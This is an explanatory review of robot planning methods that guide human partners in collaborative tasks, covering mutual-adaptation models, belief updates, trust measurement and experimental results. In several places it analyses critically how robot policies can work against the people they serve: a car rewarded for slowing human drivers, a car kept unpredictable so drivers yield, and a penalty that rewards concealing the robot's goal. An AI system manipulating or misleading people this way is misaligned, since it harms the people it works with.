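# Robot policies that guide people toward better long-term outcomes while keeping their trust

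## What it means for a robot to guide a human partner

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot share a task, and each one's actions affect what the other can usefully do next. For example, a robot arm may pass parts to an assembly worker, or an autonomous car may merge among human drivers. Sometimes the robot has information that the person lacks, and therefore a better plan. Roboticists have developed models and planning methods meant to help the robot guide the person to the better plan when it can, while keeping the person's trust.

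In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) describe a person and HERB, a mobile robot with arms, carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door (Goal A) or faces away from it (Goal B). HERB's sensor points forward, so the robot sees the door clearly only under Goal A, and the carrying goes better that way. The person does not know this. In the simulated version, the table also starts turned slightly towards Goal B, which makes Goal B look closer and gives the person a sensible reason to choose it. At each step both partners choose a direction to turn, and the table does not move if they choose different directions.

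HERB can comply and turn the table towards Goal B. The two then get the table out of the room without conflict, but not as well as they could have, and the person sees nothing that would lead them to choose differently next time.

HERB can also turn towards Goal A at every step, whatever the person does. Since the table moves only when both agree, the person has to give in or leave the job unfinished. Nikolaidis and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, expect this strategy to later reduce the person's trust and the team's performance, and say the person may eventually stop using the robot.

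HERB can instead guide its partner. It starts with Goal A, observes the response, and continues only if the partner seems willing to switch. Otherwise, it changes to Goal B and finishes the task. This takes extra time because nothing moves while the two disagree, and HERB cannot tell in advance which kind of partner it has. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe partners by their adaptability (α), the probability that a person switches to the way of working the robot has just shown. They ran the same program with three simulated partners. The partner with α = 0 never switched, so the robot changed to Goal B after two steps. The partner with α = 1 switched to Goal A after one step. The partner with α = 0.75 took several steps to switch, and the robot kept pursuing Goal A until then.

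### Influence and guidance

The general term for what HERB does to a willing partner is influence, and Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give it a formal definition. It rests on the idea of a policy: a rule that says which action to take in each situation, given the observations so far. "Turn towards Goal A until the partner has refused twice, then turn their way" is a policy. Call the robot's starting policy π₀ and the person's usual policy h₀. A new robot policy π₁ is influential if

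1. the robot's expected total reward is higher under π₁ than under π₀, and
2. the person, when working with π₁, follows some policy other than h₀.

A robot that startles its partner into stepping back has changed what the partner does, but it fails condition 1 if the task goes no better. Condition 2 rules out a robot that finds a firmer grip while its partner carries on as before. Sagheb and colleagues also limit the idea of guidance to settings where the robot and the person depend on each other. The robot's performance must depend on what the person does, and the person must be willing to change in response to the robot.

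(The formal version is a little looser than the informal one. In their introduction Sagheb and colleagues describe robots that change the person's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's performance. The two numbered conditions only require both things to happen. The gain could come from somewhere else.)

If HERB's starting policy is to comply, guiding a willing partner to Goal A counts as influence, because the partner now turns the table the other way and the reward goes up. Insisting also counts if the partner gives in and the gain outweighs the lost time. The definition does not distinguish the two because it has no term for how the person came to change or what they think of the robot afterwards.

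It also doesn't contain a term for the person's own good. Sagheb and colleagues illustrate this with one of their driving experiments, in which people steered a simulated car alongside an autonomous one. The autonomous car's reward was the negative of the human's car's speed, minus another 10 points for a collision. The drivers earned points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and getting ahead. Apart from avoiding collisions, which benefited both, anything that raised the robot's reward hurt the driver's score. A car that reliably made people brake would satisfy both conditions and leave them with worse scores.

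Guidance is therefore the kind of influence meant to bring the person to a way of working that is better for the team or for the person. The table case counts as guidance only because Nikolaidis and colleagues stipulate that Goal A earns a higher team reward, a single score shared by both partners for how well the task goes. If the person had a bad shoulder and turning the table that way hurt, the score would not reflect the pain, and the robot would keep steering towards Goal A as the better outcome. Arguments about manipulation and nudging depend on the same difference between the score and what is good for the person.

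### Policies, rewards and beliefs

A guiding robot needs some way to decide how long to hold out. The standard approach is to look for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. If R(t) is the team's reward at step t, the quantity to maximise is

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Some invented round numbers show the effect. Let Goal A be worth 10 and Goal B 6, let γ be 0.9, and let the table take three steps to reach either goal once the partners agree. Complying at once yields 6 × 0.9³, or about 4.37. If the partner were certain to come round eventually, four lost steps would still be worth it (10 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 4.78) and five would not (10 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.30).

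The partner may not switch. The robot can see the angle of the table, but the partner's willingness to switch is a hidden state, which means that it affects what happens next but no sensor can read it directly. The robot can only hold a belief about it, which in this field means a probability distribution over the possible values. After each new observation, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each value by how likely the observation would be if that value were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

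Suppose HERB's program starts by giving equal probability to two kinds of partner, one with α = 0 and one with α = 0.75. HERB turns towards Goal A, and the partner keeps turning towards Goal B. A partner with α = 0 would always do this, while one with α = 0.75 would do it one time in four. The probability that the partner has α = 0 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. After a second refusal, it rises to about 0.94. If the partner had switched to Goal A once, it would have dropped to zero.

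A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, puts these pieces together. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, lists the ingredients: the possible states, actions and observations, the probabilities that link them, a reward, a discount factor, a starting belief and, in the finite version, a number of steps. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.) If the robot takes action a and then observes o, the new belief b′ in each state s′ is

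b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over all the states s that the world might have been in. T is the probability of moving from s to s′, O is the probability of observing o in s′, and η rescales the result. In the example with two kinds of partner, the hidden trait never changes, so the sum leaves the belief unchanged and the update only reweights it. Trust rises and falls, so updating a belief about it requires the whole formula.

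Solving a POMDP means finding the best action for every belief, and an action can be worth taking partly for what it reveals. In the invented example, HERB can comply at once for 4.37, or try Goal A for one step and comply if the partner refuses. The chance of a switch on that first try is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. A switch leads to 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.56 and a refusal to 6 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.94, for an average of about 4.92, so trying is better. After one refusal, the chance of a switch falls to 0.15. Trying again is then worth about 4.33 from that point on, against 4.37 for complying, so HERB should give way. This rule of trying once and then yielding follows from the rewards and the belief. With a discount factor closer to 1, or a higher initial probability that the partner will switch, HERB would try for longer.

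Real problems have far more states, and keeping a probability for each one takes a lot of computation. But much of the state is usually visible. A mixed-observability Markov decision process, or MOMDP, splits each state into a visible part x and a hidden part y and keeps a belief over y alone. *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (2020) notes that this helps when the hidden part has far fewer possible values than the full state. The table-carrying model easily meets this condition. Nikolaidis and colleagues count 734 visible states, made up of the table's angle and the recent modes of both partners. A mode is one complete way of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise. They allow five values of α, so there are 3,670 states in all, but the belief consists of only five numbers. To describe how a person with a given α behaves, they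 add a model in which people respond only to the last few steps.

### Trust

That calculation includes no penalty for HERB annoying its partner. Neither does the reward that Nikolaidis and colleagues used, which is positive at the two goals and zero everywhere else. They left trust out of the planning and asked about it afterwards in a questionnaire.

Trust here means the person's willingness to rely on the robot. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition researchers still use, describes trust more precisely as an attitude in which the person expects the machine to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, but an operator who trusts an automatic system and intends to use it may not have time to switch it on.

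Calibrated trust matches what a machine can actually do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is over-trust, and it leads to misuse. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Trust that falls short of the machine's capability, which Lee and See call distrust and others call under-trust, leads to disuse. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. On a graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust is the diagonal line, with over-trust above it and under-trust below.

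In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues observed under-trust in a laboratory experiment where people cleared a table with a robot arm. The arm could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would break.

In Lee and See's terms, trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, and high functional specificity when it applies to particular functions of the machine. HERB's partner might trust the robot's grip completely but not trust its choice of direction at all, and a single overall trust score would average the two.

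### What a trust score measures

Chen and colleagues measured trust with four questions that go back to the psychologist Muir, each answered on a seven-point scale. Participants rated how well they could predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trusted it overall. Nikolaidis and colleagues measured trust by asking participants to rate one statement, "HERB is trustworthy", on a five-point scale at the end of the task.

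Single questions of this sort are common. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) collected thirty measures and found that researchers most often used scales they had made themselves, many with only one item. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in research on robots, where nine of 34 articles relied on custom questions and ten did not define trust. Researchers can also record heart rate, skin conductance or eye movements, but *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) notes that these signals are hard to interpret, while questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat.

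The wording of a questionnaire item can change what it measures. Kohn and colleagues distinguish a person's judgement of the machine's qualities, the attitude of trust, and the behaviour that expresses it. "HERB is trustworthy" measures a person's judgement of HERB, while "I trusted HERB to do the right thing at the right time", from the same questionnaire, measures the person's own attitude.

Behaviour gives a different kind of evidence, which experimenters can collect in the table-clearing task by counting how often the person takes the object the robot is reaching for. A low intervention rate suggests trust, but the rate also depends on the stakes. Chen and colleagues awarded 2 points when the robot cleared a can of fish and deducted 4 when it dropped one. For the wine glass, they awarded 3 and deducted 9. Stepping in scored nothing. A participant who cares only about points should let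 the robot take the can if its chance of success is above two in three, and the glass only if it is above three in four. Someone who puts the robot's chances at 70% for both objects will therefore leave it the can but take the glass, even though their opinion of the robot is the same.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a driving-simulator study whose results fit this. Its 40 drivers used a car that could drive itself for stretches, and they took over more often and reported less trust on a high-risk drive than on a low-risk one. The high-risk drive combined rain, poor visibility and a threatened loss of pay with slight swerves by the car itself. The swerves were a fair reason to trust the car less, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of risky conditions.

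People's trust ratings can also fail to match their behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlation between how much people trust automation and how much they depend on it, and found it quite low on average. In the experiment reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. People's dependence on the automation changed with its reliability, but their trust ratings stayed the same.

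So a high rating doesn't prove that a robot is trustworthy. The rating reflects a person's view of the robot, whereas Lee and See use "trustworthiness" to mean the robot's capability. People who have not yet seen a robot fail could still rate it highly.

A robot can influence people and still get a low trust rating from them. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove a simulated car against three versions of an autonomous car that was trying to merge in front of them. The version designed purely for influence stayed hard to predict so that drivers would keep yielding. It held drivers back far better than the most transparent version, but its median trust rating was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the transparent car. The study again measured trust with one item, about whether the driver trusted the car to behave safely, and we can't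 tell from the rating alone whether the drivers judged the car correctly.

Personal autonomy, the ability to choose and act for one's own reasons, is separate from both trust and results. HERB's partner could reach Goal A, earn a good team score and think highly of the robot, yet still know nothing about the sensor. A spoken message about the sensor would give them the reason and leave the choice to them.

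## Estimating whether a person will change course

To guide a partner, a robot has to predict what they will do when the two disagree. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov et al., 2016) proposes the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, in which people look back over the last few steps and then either carry on as before or copy the robot. This is simpler than assuming, as much of game theory does, that people work out the best strategy open to them. Nikolaidis and colleagues doubt that this assumption fits someone who is unsure how the robot will act and has little time to respond.

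The term "bounded" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. Game theorists later applied this idea in models of players who remember only recent moves.

### A partner with a short memory

The model has four parts.

1. There is a fixed list of modes. The table task has two: both partners turn the table clockwise, which leads to Goal A, or both turn it counter-clockwise, which leads to Goal B.
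2. The person remembers the last k steps. Whichever mode the robot followed most often in those steps counts as the robot's mode, and the person's own most frequent mode counts as theirs.
3. If the two modes differ, the person acts on the robot's mode at the next step with probability α, their adaptability, and on their own mode with probability 1 − α.
4. With a small probability ε, the person does something else.

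The short memory keeps the problem manageable. Suppose the table has ten possible angles, each partner has two possible actions, and k is 3. A complete record of the recent past includes four table angles and three actions by each partner, giving 10⁴ × 2³ × 2³ = 640,000 possible records. Keeping only the current angle and each partner's last three modes cuts this to 10 × 2³ × 2³ = 640.

The ε term stops one odd action from distorting the estimate of α. In the 2017 version of the model, it covers actions that belong to neither the person's mode nor the robot's. When such an action occurs, the robot does not update its belief about α, but it still adds the action to the history it uses to infer the person's mode at the next step. The table task has only two modes, so when the person and robot disagree, every action belongs to one of their modes. In that task, ε therefore matters only when they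 already share a mode and the person suddenly turns the other way.

α describes what a person does and leaves out why. Someone who switches because they have guessed that the robot needs to see the door has the same α as someone who switches because they are tired of arguing with a machine.

### Adaptability as a hidden variable

If HERB knew its partner's α, it could plan directly. With α = 1 it should turn towards Goal A and wait one step, and with α = 0 it should go along with Goal B at once. Because it has to find out α during the task, Nikolaidis and colleagues make α the hidden part y of a MOMDP and leave everything else in the visible part x. After the robot takes action a and the person takes action h, the new belief is

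b′(y′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σ Tx(x′ | s, a, h) · Ty(y′ | s, a, h) · π(h | x, y) · b(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of y. Tx and Ty describe how the visible and hidden parts change, and π is the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, which gives the probability that a person with adaptability y takes each action. The other symbols mean the same as in the general POMDP update.

Most of this drops out in the table task. α stays constant, so Ty only carries each value over to the next step. Once both actions are known, the table's movement does not depend on α, so η absorbs Tx and O. That leaves

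b′(α) = η · π(h | x, α) · b(α)

When the partners' modes differ, π is α if the person switches and 1 − α if they don't. A switch therefore multiplies the probability of each value of α by α, and a refusal multiplies it by 1 − α.

If HERB turns towards Goal A and the person towards Goal B at the first step, the person's choice shows only what they prefer. It doesn't count as a refusal to change course, because they had not yet seen the robot do anything. HERB starts updating its estimate of whether the person will change course at the second step, when they have seen it turn towards Goal A and can respond.

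Finding the exact best policy for a MOMDP like this is too hard in practice, so Nikolaidis and colleagues use an approximate solver called SARSOP. It concentrates on a sample of the beliefs that the robot could reach by acting well, rather than on every possible belief. SARSOP computes the policy before the task begins. During the task, HERB takes the action that the policy gives for its current belief, observes what the person does, and updates the belief. The solver can handle hundreds of thousands of states, so it can easily handle the 3,670 in the table task. Nikolaidis and colleagues checked that their five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) were enough to capture the behaviour they saw in this task.

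### A worked example

This simplified example leaves out ε and the uninformative first clash. It also counts each reward when the partners agree, because the remaining turning delays both goals equally. The reward is 10 for Goal A and 6 for Goal B, and the discount factor is 0.88.

HERB starts by giving each of the five values of α a probability of 0.2. The chance that the partner switches at the next step is the mean of α, 0.5. If the partner refuses, HERB multiplies the five probabilities by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 and rescales them. They become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the mean of α falls to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17.

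Yielding now earns 6. Insisting for one more step and then yielding if necessary costs one step of discounting, and earns 10 with probability α and 6 otherwise. Its expected value is

0.88 × (10α + 6(1 − α)) = 0.88(6 + 4α)

with the mean of the belief in place of α.

| Refusals so far | Probability of α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Mean | Insist once more, then yield | Yield now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
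| 0 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50 | 7.04 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0 | 0.25 | 6.16 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03, 0 | 0.17 | 5.87 | 6 |

HERB should therefore insist after one refusal and yield after two. Planning further ahead doesn't change this, because each refusal lowers the mean. Once another try isn't worth making, no later try will be either.

The same calculation gives a general rule for this simplified task. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards for the two goals, the robot should insist as long as

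mean α > (1 − γ) · R(B) / (γ · (R(A) − R(B)))

Here the threshold is about 0.20. It falls as Goal A becomes more valuable and rises as delay is discounted more heavily. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) uses rewards of 20 and 15 for the table task and a discount factor of 0.9. With those values the threshold is one third, and a robot that began with a uniform belief would yield after a single refusal.

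HERB has three strategies in this example. Averaged over the five kinds of partner, complying at once earns 6.00, insisting for ever earns about 6.32, and guiding with at most two tries earns about 7.11. Insisting earns more than complying even though the partner with α = 0 never gives in and the table never leaves the room.

Guiding also has a drawback for people who are slow to switch. A partner with α = 0.25 would eventually switch, but has a 56% chance (0.75²) of refusing twice, after which HERB stops trying and the partner ends up at Goal B.

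The uniform starting belief is also an assumption, and Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues replaced it with one learned from data. They had people carry the simulated table with a robot that would not give way, and estimated each person's α as the number of times they switched divided by the number of disagreements. Someone who switched at the first disagreement scored 1, and someone who switched at the fourth scored 0.25. The distribution of these scores became the robot's starting belief. A different starting belief can change what the robot does. If HERB in the worked example began with a probability of 0.6 that α = 0 and 0.1 for each other value, one refusal would lower the mean from 0.25 to about 0.08, and HERB would yield one step sooner.

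In the table task, the robot learns about its partner while pursuing the goal it prefers anyway. In a longer task, it might instead resist the person solely to learn from their response. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe moving a table across a room and then through a narrow corridor, where disagreement might have much worse consequences. The best policy might then be for the robot to disagree early, when the consequences are small, even if the person is already doing the right thing at that stage.

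### Where trust comes in

The worked example includes only payoffs, delays and probabilities of switching. Like the full program, it leaves out trust. HERB yields to a stubborn partner because it earns no reward while the table isn't moving. In the doctoral thesis *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) explains that the discount factor "implicitly penalizes disagreement" in this way. If people lose trust in a robot that never gives way, yielding to those who won't change course will keep their trust as a by-product.

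This protection covers only people who refuse. A partner who switches reluctantly, and thinks less of HERB for it, counts as a complete success.

It also depends on the payoffs. If Goal A paid 100 in the worked example and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall below 0.01 and HERB would go on insisting until its partner had refused twelve times. No term in the reward would register what those refusals did to the person's opinion of the robot. The thesis describes the limiting case: if the better goal pays far more and disagreement has no direct cost, the robot will always insist. (In the table task it would still yield to someone who was certain never to switch, since it could not reach Goal A without them.)

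The bigger limitation is that disagreement has to stall the task. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting where it doesn't. A person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles, and the robot has reason to prefer the other. The joystick only sends a signal, and the robot decides how the arm moves. A robot optimized only for the task would ignore the joystick and always go straight to its preferred bottle.

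They therefore added an explicit penalty, C, to the robot's reward at each step when its mode appears to differ from the person's. C was −0.32, the better bottle was worth 11, and the other bottle was worth 10. Ignoring discounting, three steps of open disagreement reduce the reward by 0.96, almost all of the one point the robot could gain.

This works only within a narrow range of penalties. In simulations for the thesis, Nikolaidis varied the penalty C and found that below 0.32 the robot always went to its own bottle, however adaptable its partner was. At 0.45 or more, it nearly always ended up at the partner's bottle. The robot's behaviour resembles guidance only between those two values, and people's trust did not determine where that range fell. Nikolaidis suggests adding trust to the model as another hidden variable and including it in the reward. The planner that Chen, Nikolaidis and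 colleagues built for their table-clearing task includes trust as a hidden variable.

The penalty also has two side effects. First, a move that conceals the robot's goal incurs a smaller penalty than one that reveals it. The person cannot see the robot's mode and has to infer it from the arm's movement, so the robot multiplies C by the probability that the person would assign to its heading for the other bottle. If the arm moves straight ahead between the bottles and the person gives each one a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.16 instead of 0.32.

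The second problem appeared with stubborn simulated partners (α = 0). These partners should always have got the bottle they wanted, but on average the team scored higher than that bottle was worth. Some of them pushed the joystick forward at first, which was ambiguous. By the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, the arm was already close to its own preferred bottle, and it carried on. The penalty didn't protect these partners, because giving way that late would have lost more reward than the penalty took away.

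Leaving trust out of the robot's reward is reasonable when a disagreement stops the work, the better way is only moderately better, and a few clashes do little harm in themselves. Mathematics can establish the first condition, but measuring how a few clashes affect trust requires experiments with people.

### How much memory to assume

Nikolaidis and colleagues first tried the smallest value of k, 1, which means that the person responds only to the previous step. In a pilot study with 30 people, most gave the robot high ratings for satisfaction and trust, but some were strongly dissatisfied. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot had switched back and forth, like two pedestrians who meet on a narrow street and keep stepping to the same side.

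In one failed interaction, HERB turns towards Goal A twice while its partner turns towards Goal B. HERB lowers its estimate of the partner's adaptability, so it switches to Goal B at the third step. The partner gives in at the same step and turns towards Goal A, so they still disagree. At the fourth step, the partner goes back to Goal B.

An onlooker would see the partner returning to their original preference, Goal B. With k = 1, however, HERB's record contains only the third step, when it turned towards Goal B and the partner turned towards Goal A. The partner's turn towards Goal B therefore appears to copy HERB's previous move. HERB raises its estimate of α and goes back to insisting on Goal A, even though the partner has just shown that they don't want it.

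With k = 3, the record covers all three earlier steps. The partner's most frequent mode is still Goal B and HERB's is still Goal A, so the same action counts as a refusal. Under the simplified update, the mean of the belief is 0.5 just before the fourth step in both versions, then rises to 0.575 with k = 1 and falls to 0.425 with k = 3. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' sample runs, the robot gave way at this point with k = 3 but not with k = 1.

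The main experiment therefore used k = 3. With two modes, each step added to the memory multiplies the number of possible records by four. A longer memory also makes the robot slower to react when someone really changes. For example, after two turns towards Goal B and one towards Goal A, the majority is still Goal B, so the model treats the person as not having changed.

No single value of k suits every task. In the joystick task, k = 1 was enough because most people who changed their minds did so in response to the robot's latest move. The researchers chose k for both tasks from how people behaved, so a designer with a new task would also need to run a pilot study.

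### What the robot takes as given

HERB's designers have to supply the list of modes. They can write it by hand, as with the two ways of turning a table, or derive it by grouping recorded demonstrations. If people can be expected to move efficiently toward a goal, a planner can predict the path to each possible goal. If the task resembles a coordination game, the modes can be the game's stable solutions, such as each partner keeping to a different side of a corridor.

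The model for the table task also assumes that an action reveals the person's mode. This fails with the joystick, because someone pushing it forward could be going for either bottle, and people's hands slip. The joystick model therefore uses a joint belief over α and the person's current mode. It also assumes that the person is unsure which bottle the robot is going for, so the probability of a switch is α multiplied by the probability the person assigns to the robot going for the other bottle. Someone with α = 0.75 who thinks the arm is equally likely to be heading for either bottle would switch with probability 0.375.

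A more serious assumption is that the robot knows which mode is better. Its belief covers only the person's adaptability and, in the joystick version, their mode, so when a partner refuses, the robot can conclude that they are less adaptable but never that they might be right. Suppose HERB's partner sees a loose cable on the floor along the route to Goal A, so they keep turning the other way. HERB would infer that the partner is stubborn and give way for that reason. If the partner ignored the cable and followed HERB, it would infer that they are adaptable.

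Other methods learn the person's preference instead of trying to change it. In cross-training, for example, the partners swap roles so that the robot can infer what the person wants. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest combining this with guidance, but leave it for future work.

The bounded-memory model also equates adapting with copying. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), a short paper with the same title as the thesis, presents it alongside an alternative in which people choose whatever seems best to them, given what they believe the payoffs to be. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the robot's actions may correct them. People in this alternative model change course because they have learned something about the task, whereas in the bounded-memory model they respond to a change in the robot's actions without necessarily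 understanding the task any better.

The model also assumes that α, the person's adaptability, stays constant during the task. The thesis relaxes this assumption only for robots that can speak, whose remarks may change α. Nikolaidis and colleagues consider the bounded-memory model adequate for fairly fast tasks with well-defined steps. They expect more complicated behaviour when people think back over a long history or reason about what the other side believes, as poker players do. Guidance can itself give people a reason to think this way. A partner who notices that HERB gives way after two refusals can refuse twice, and the robot will estimate their adaptability as low when they have actually learned its policy. Sagheb and colleagues similarly say that the methods robots use to influence people work in the short term but lose their effect as people adapt.

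## What the first guiding experiments found

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their planner on people in experiments reported in 2016 and 2017. All the participants initially wanted to do the task differently from the robot, and about half of those who worked with the guiding robot switched to its way. Participants trusted the guiding robot about as much as one that followed their preferences, and somewhat more than one that never gave way. But when the robot yielded to people who refused to switch, many concluded that they could get their way by refusing.

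### The table-carrying study

In the first experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the table-carrying task online. They recruited participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $0.50 each. Participants chose which way they preferred to turn the table, then clicked buttons to turn it. If HERB had picked the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise, they saw a message that they and the robot had tried to turn it in different directions.

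The researchers excluded anyone who already preferred Goal A, because HERB would have had nothing to change. They also excluded people who failed attention checks or left the task incomplete. The remaining 69 people had each worked with one of three robots:

1. The fixed robot always turned the table towards Goal A.
2. The mutual-adaptation robot ran the guiding program.
3. The cross-training robot learned what the person wanted and then did that.

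Cross-training comes from human teams, whose members swap jobs to learn what their colleagues need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted it for robots in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*. First the person and the robot do their own jobs, and the robot learns what the person tends to do. Then they swap, and the robot raises the reward for each action that the person takes in the robot's role. The robot computes a new policy from the updated rewards and what it learned about the person's actions.

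In Nikolaidis and Shah's experiment, 36 people trained an industrial arm named Abbie to drill screws that they had placed. One group cross-trained with a simulated Abbie, and the other rated each of its actions as good, neutral or bad. Both groups then worked with the real arm. The cross-training group agreed more strongly that Abbie was trustworthy (a mean of 4.05 out of 5, against 3.00). Among the 20 people who liked to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one, those who had cross-trained also waited less (7.2 seconds, against 10.2). Cross-training was therefore a demanding baseline for trust in a guiding robot.

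In the table task, 13 of the 23 people who worked with the mutual-adaptation robot (57%) finished their last trial at Goal A, compared with 6 of the 23 who cross-trained (26%, p = 0.036). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two robots had the same effect. If one of the 13 had not finished there, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Guidance probably brought more people to Goal A, but the experiment was too small to show how many more.

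Some people in the cross-training group reached Goal A even though their robot was trying to learn their preference. They had already tried Goal A in the first phase, before the partners swapped roles, when HERB turned the table towards it. That one demonstration may have been enough to persuade some of them to choose it.

Everyone who worked with the fixed robot ended up at Goal A, because the task could not end any other way. Anyone who gave up in annoyance would have left incomplete data and been excluded from the results. Judged only by the table's final position, the fixed robot was the best of the three. The case for guidance therefore depends on how the robot's insistence affects trust.

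The evidence on trust is weak. People agreed more strongly with the statement "HERB is trustworthy" after working with the mutual-adaptation robot than after working with the fixed one, but this was a single item on a five-point scale, and the result (p = 0.048) only just passes the 0.05 cut-off. Nikolaidis and colleagues had also predicted that people would be more satisfied with the mutual-adaptation robot, but they found no significant difference on either of the statements testing this, one about satisfaction with the team's performance and one about collaborating well. A standard correction for testing three statements at once would lower the cut-off to about 0.017, which the trust result misses.

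The reported test statistic also roughly indicates the size of the effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had worked with the guiding robot would have given the higher trust rating about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. If people trusted the two robots equally, the figure would be 50%.

Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that satisfaction didn't differ because people had only a short interaction through a screen. That is plausible, but it's also a reason to be careful with the trust rating, which came from the same interaction and not from physically carrying a table with a robot that pulled the other way.

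The comparison with cross-training is firmer. It used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out the mutual-adaptation robot being worse by more than a chosen margin, here half a point on the five-point scale. The robot passed on trust (p < 0.001), the quality of its actions and the quality of the collaboration. It also passed on satisfaction and perceived intelligence, but those two results were no longer significant after correcting for testing five ratings.

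Participants' comments help explain the difference in trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues report that some people who didn't want to switch complained that the fixed robot was "stubborn" or "incapable of adapting to my efforts". Similar participants who worked with the mutual-adaptation robot said that it had tried to anticipate their moves. In the ratings, less adaptable people tended to trust the fixed robot less (r = 0.452, p = 0.091), but there was no such relationship among people who worked with the mutual-adaptation robot (r = −0.066). These results fit the idea that yielding protects the trust of people whom a fixed robot would have forced to give in, although the correlation for the fixed robot could well be due to chance.

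People who did switch often had to guess why HERB was turning the other way. A few guessed correctly that this would let it face the door. Others thought there was no room to turn the table their way, or that the robot couldn't move backwards. They reached the better goal but with a mistaken idea of what the robot could do, and someone who thinks HERB can't move backwards may stand in the wrong place next time.

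### Steering a robot arm

The joystick task gave guidance a harder test because the arm could reach its preferred bottle whatever the person did. Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 51 people from the local community to use a real robot arm. After two practice sessions, participants said which of two bottles they wanted the arm to pick up first. The researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice. Each person did the task three times with one of three versions of the robot:

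- With no adaptation, the arm always went to the bottle that the robot preferred.
- With one-way adaptation, the robot worked out which bottle the person wanted and helped them reach it.
- With mutual adaptation, the robot tried to lead the person to its own bottle but followed them if they insisted.

In the mutual-adaptation group, 9 of 16 people were steering towards the robot's bottle by the final trial, and 12 had done so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people in the one-way group ever changed bottles. In interviews, all but one of the people who had switched gave reasons related to how the robot had behaved. This is better evidence that the robot caused the change than the table study provided, because the one-way robot never showed people the alternative.

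The performance scores are less informative because they reflect only how often the arm went to each bottle, not time, effort or spills. The robot's own bottle was worth more by definition, so the robot with no adaptation got a perfect score. Mutual adaptation scored lower than that (p < 0.001) but higher than one-way adaptation (p = 0.001).

The researchers measured trust by combining ratings of two statements, "The robot was trustworthy" and one about trusting it to do the right thing at the right time. Average trust differed among the three groups (F(2,48) = 8.37, p = 0.001). It was 3.94 out of 5 with mutual adaptation, significantly higher than with no adaptation (p = 0.010). People also felt they had collaborated better with the mutual-adaptation robot (p = 0.017). This study supports guiding over insisting more strongly than the table study does, because it used a real robot arm, measured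 trust with two items and found a smaller p-value.

However, the comparison has a serious flaw. The researchers told the one-way and mutual-adaptation groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They did not warn the no-adaptation group, whose robot was most likely to ignore the joystick. Some people in that group may have thought the equipment was broken. The group's lower trust could come partly from the missing warning, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the robot's failure to adapt.

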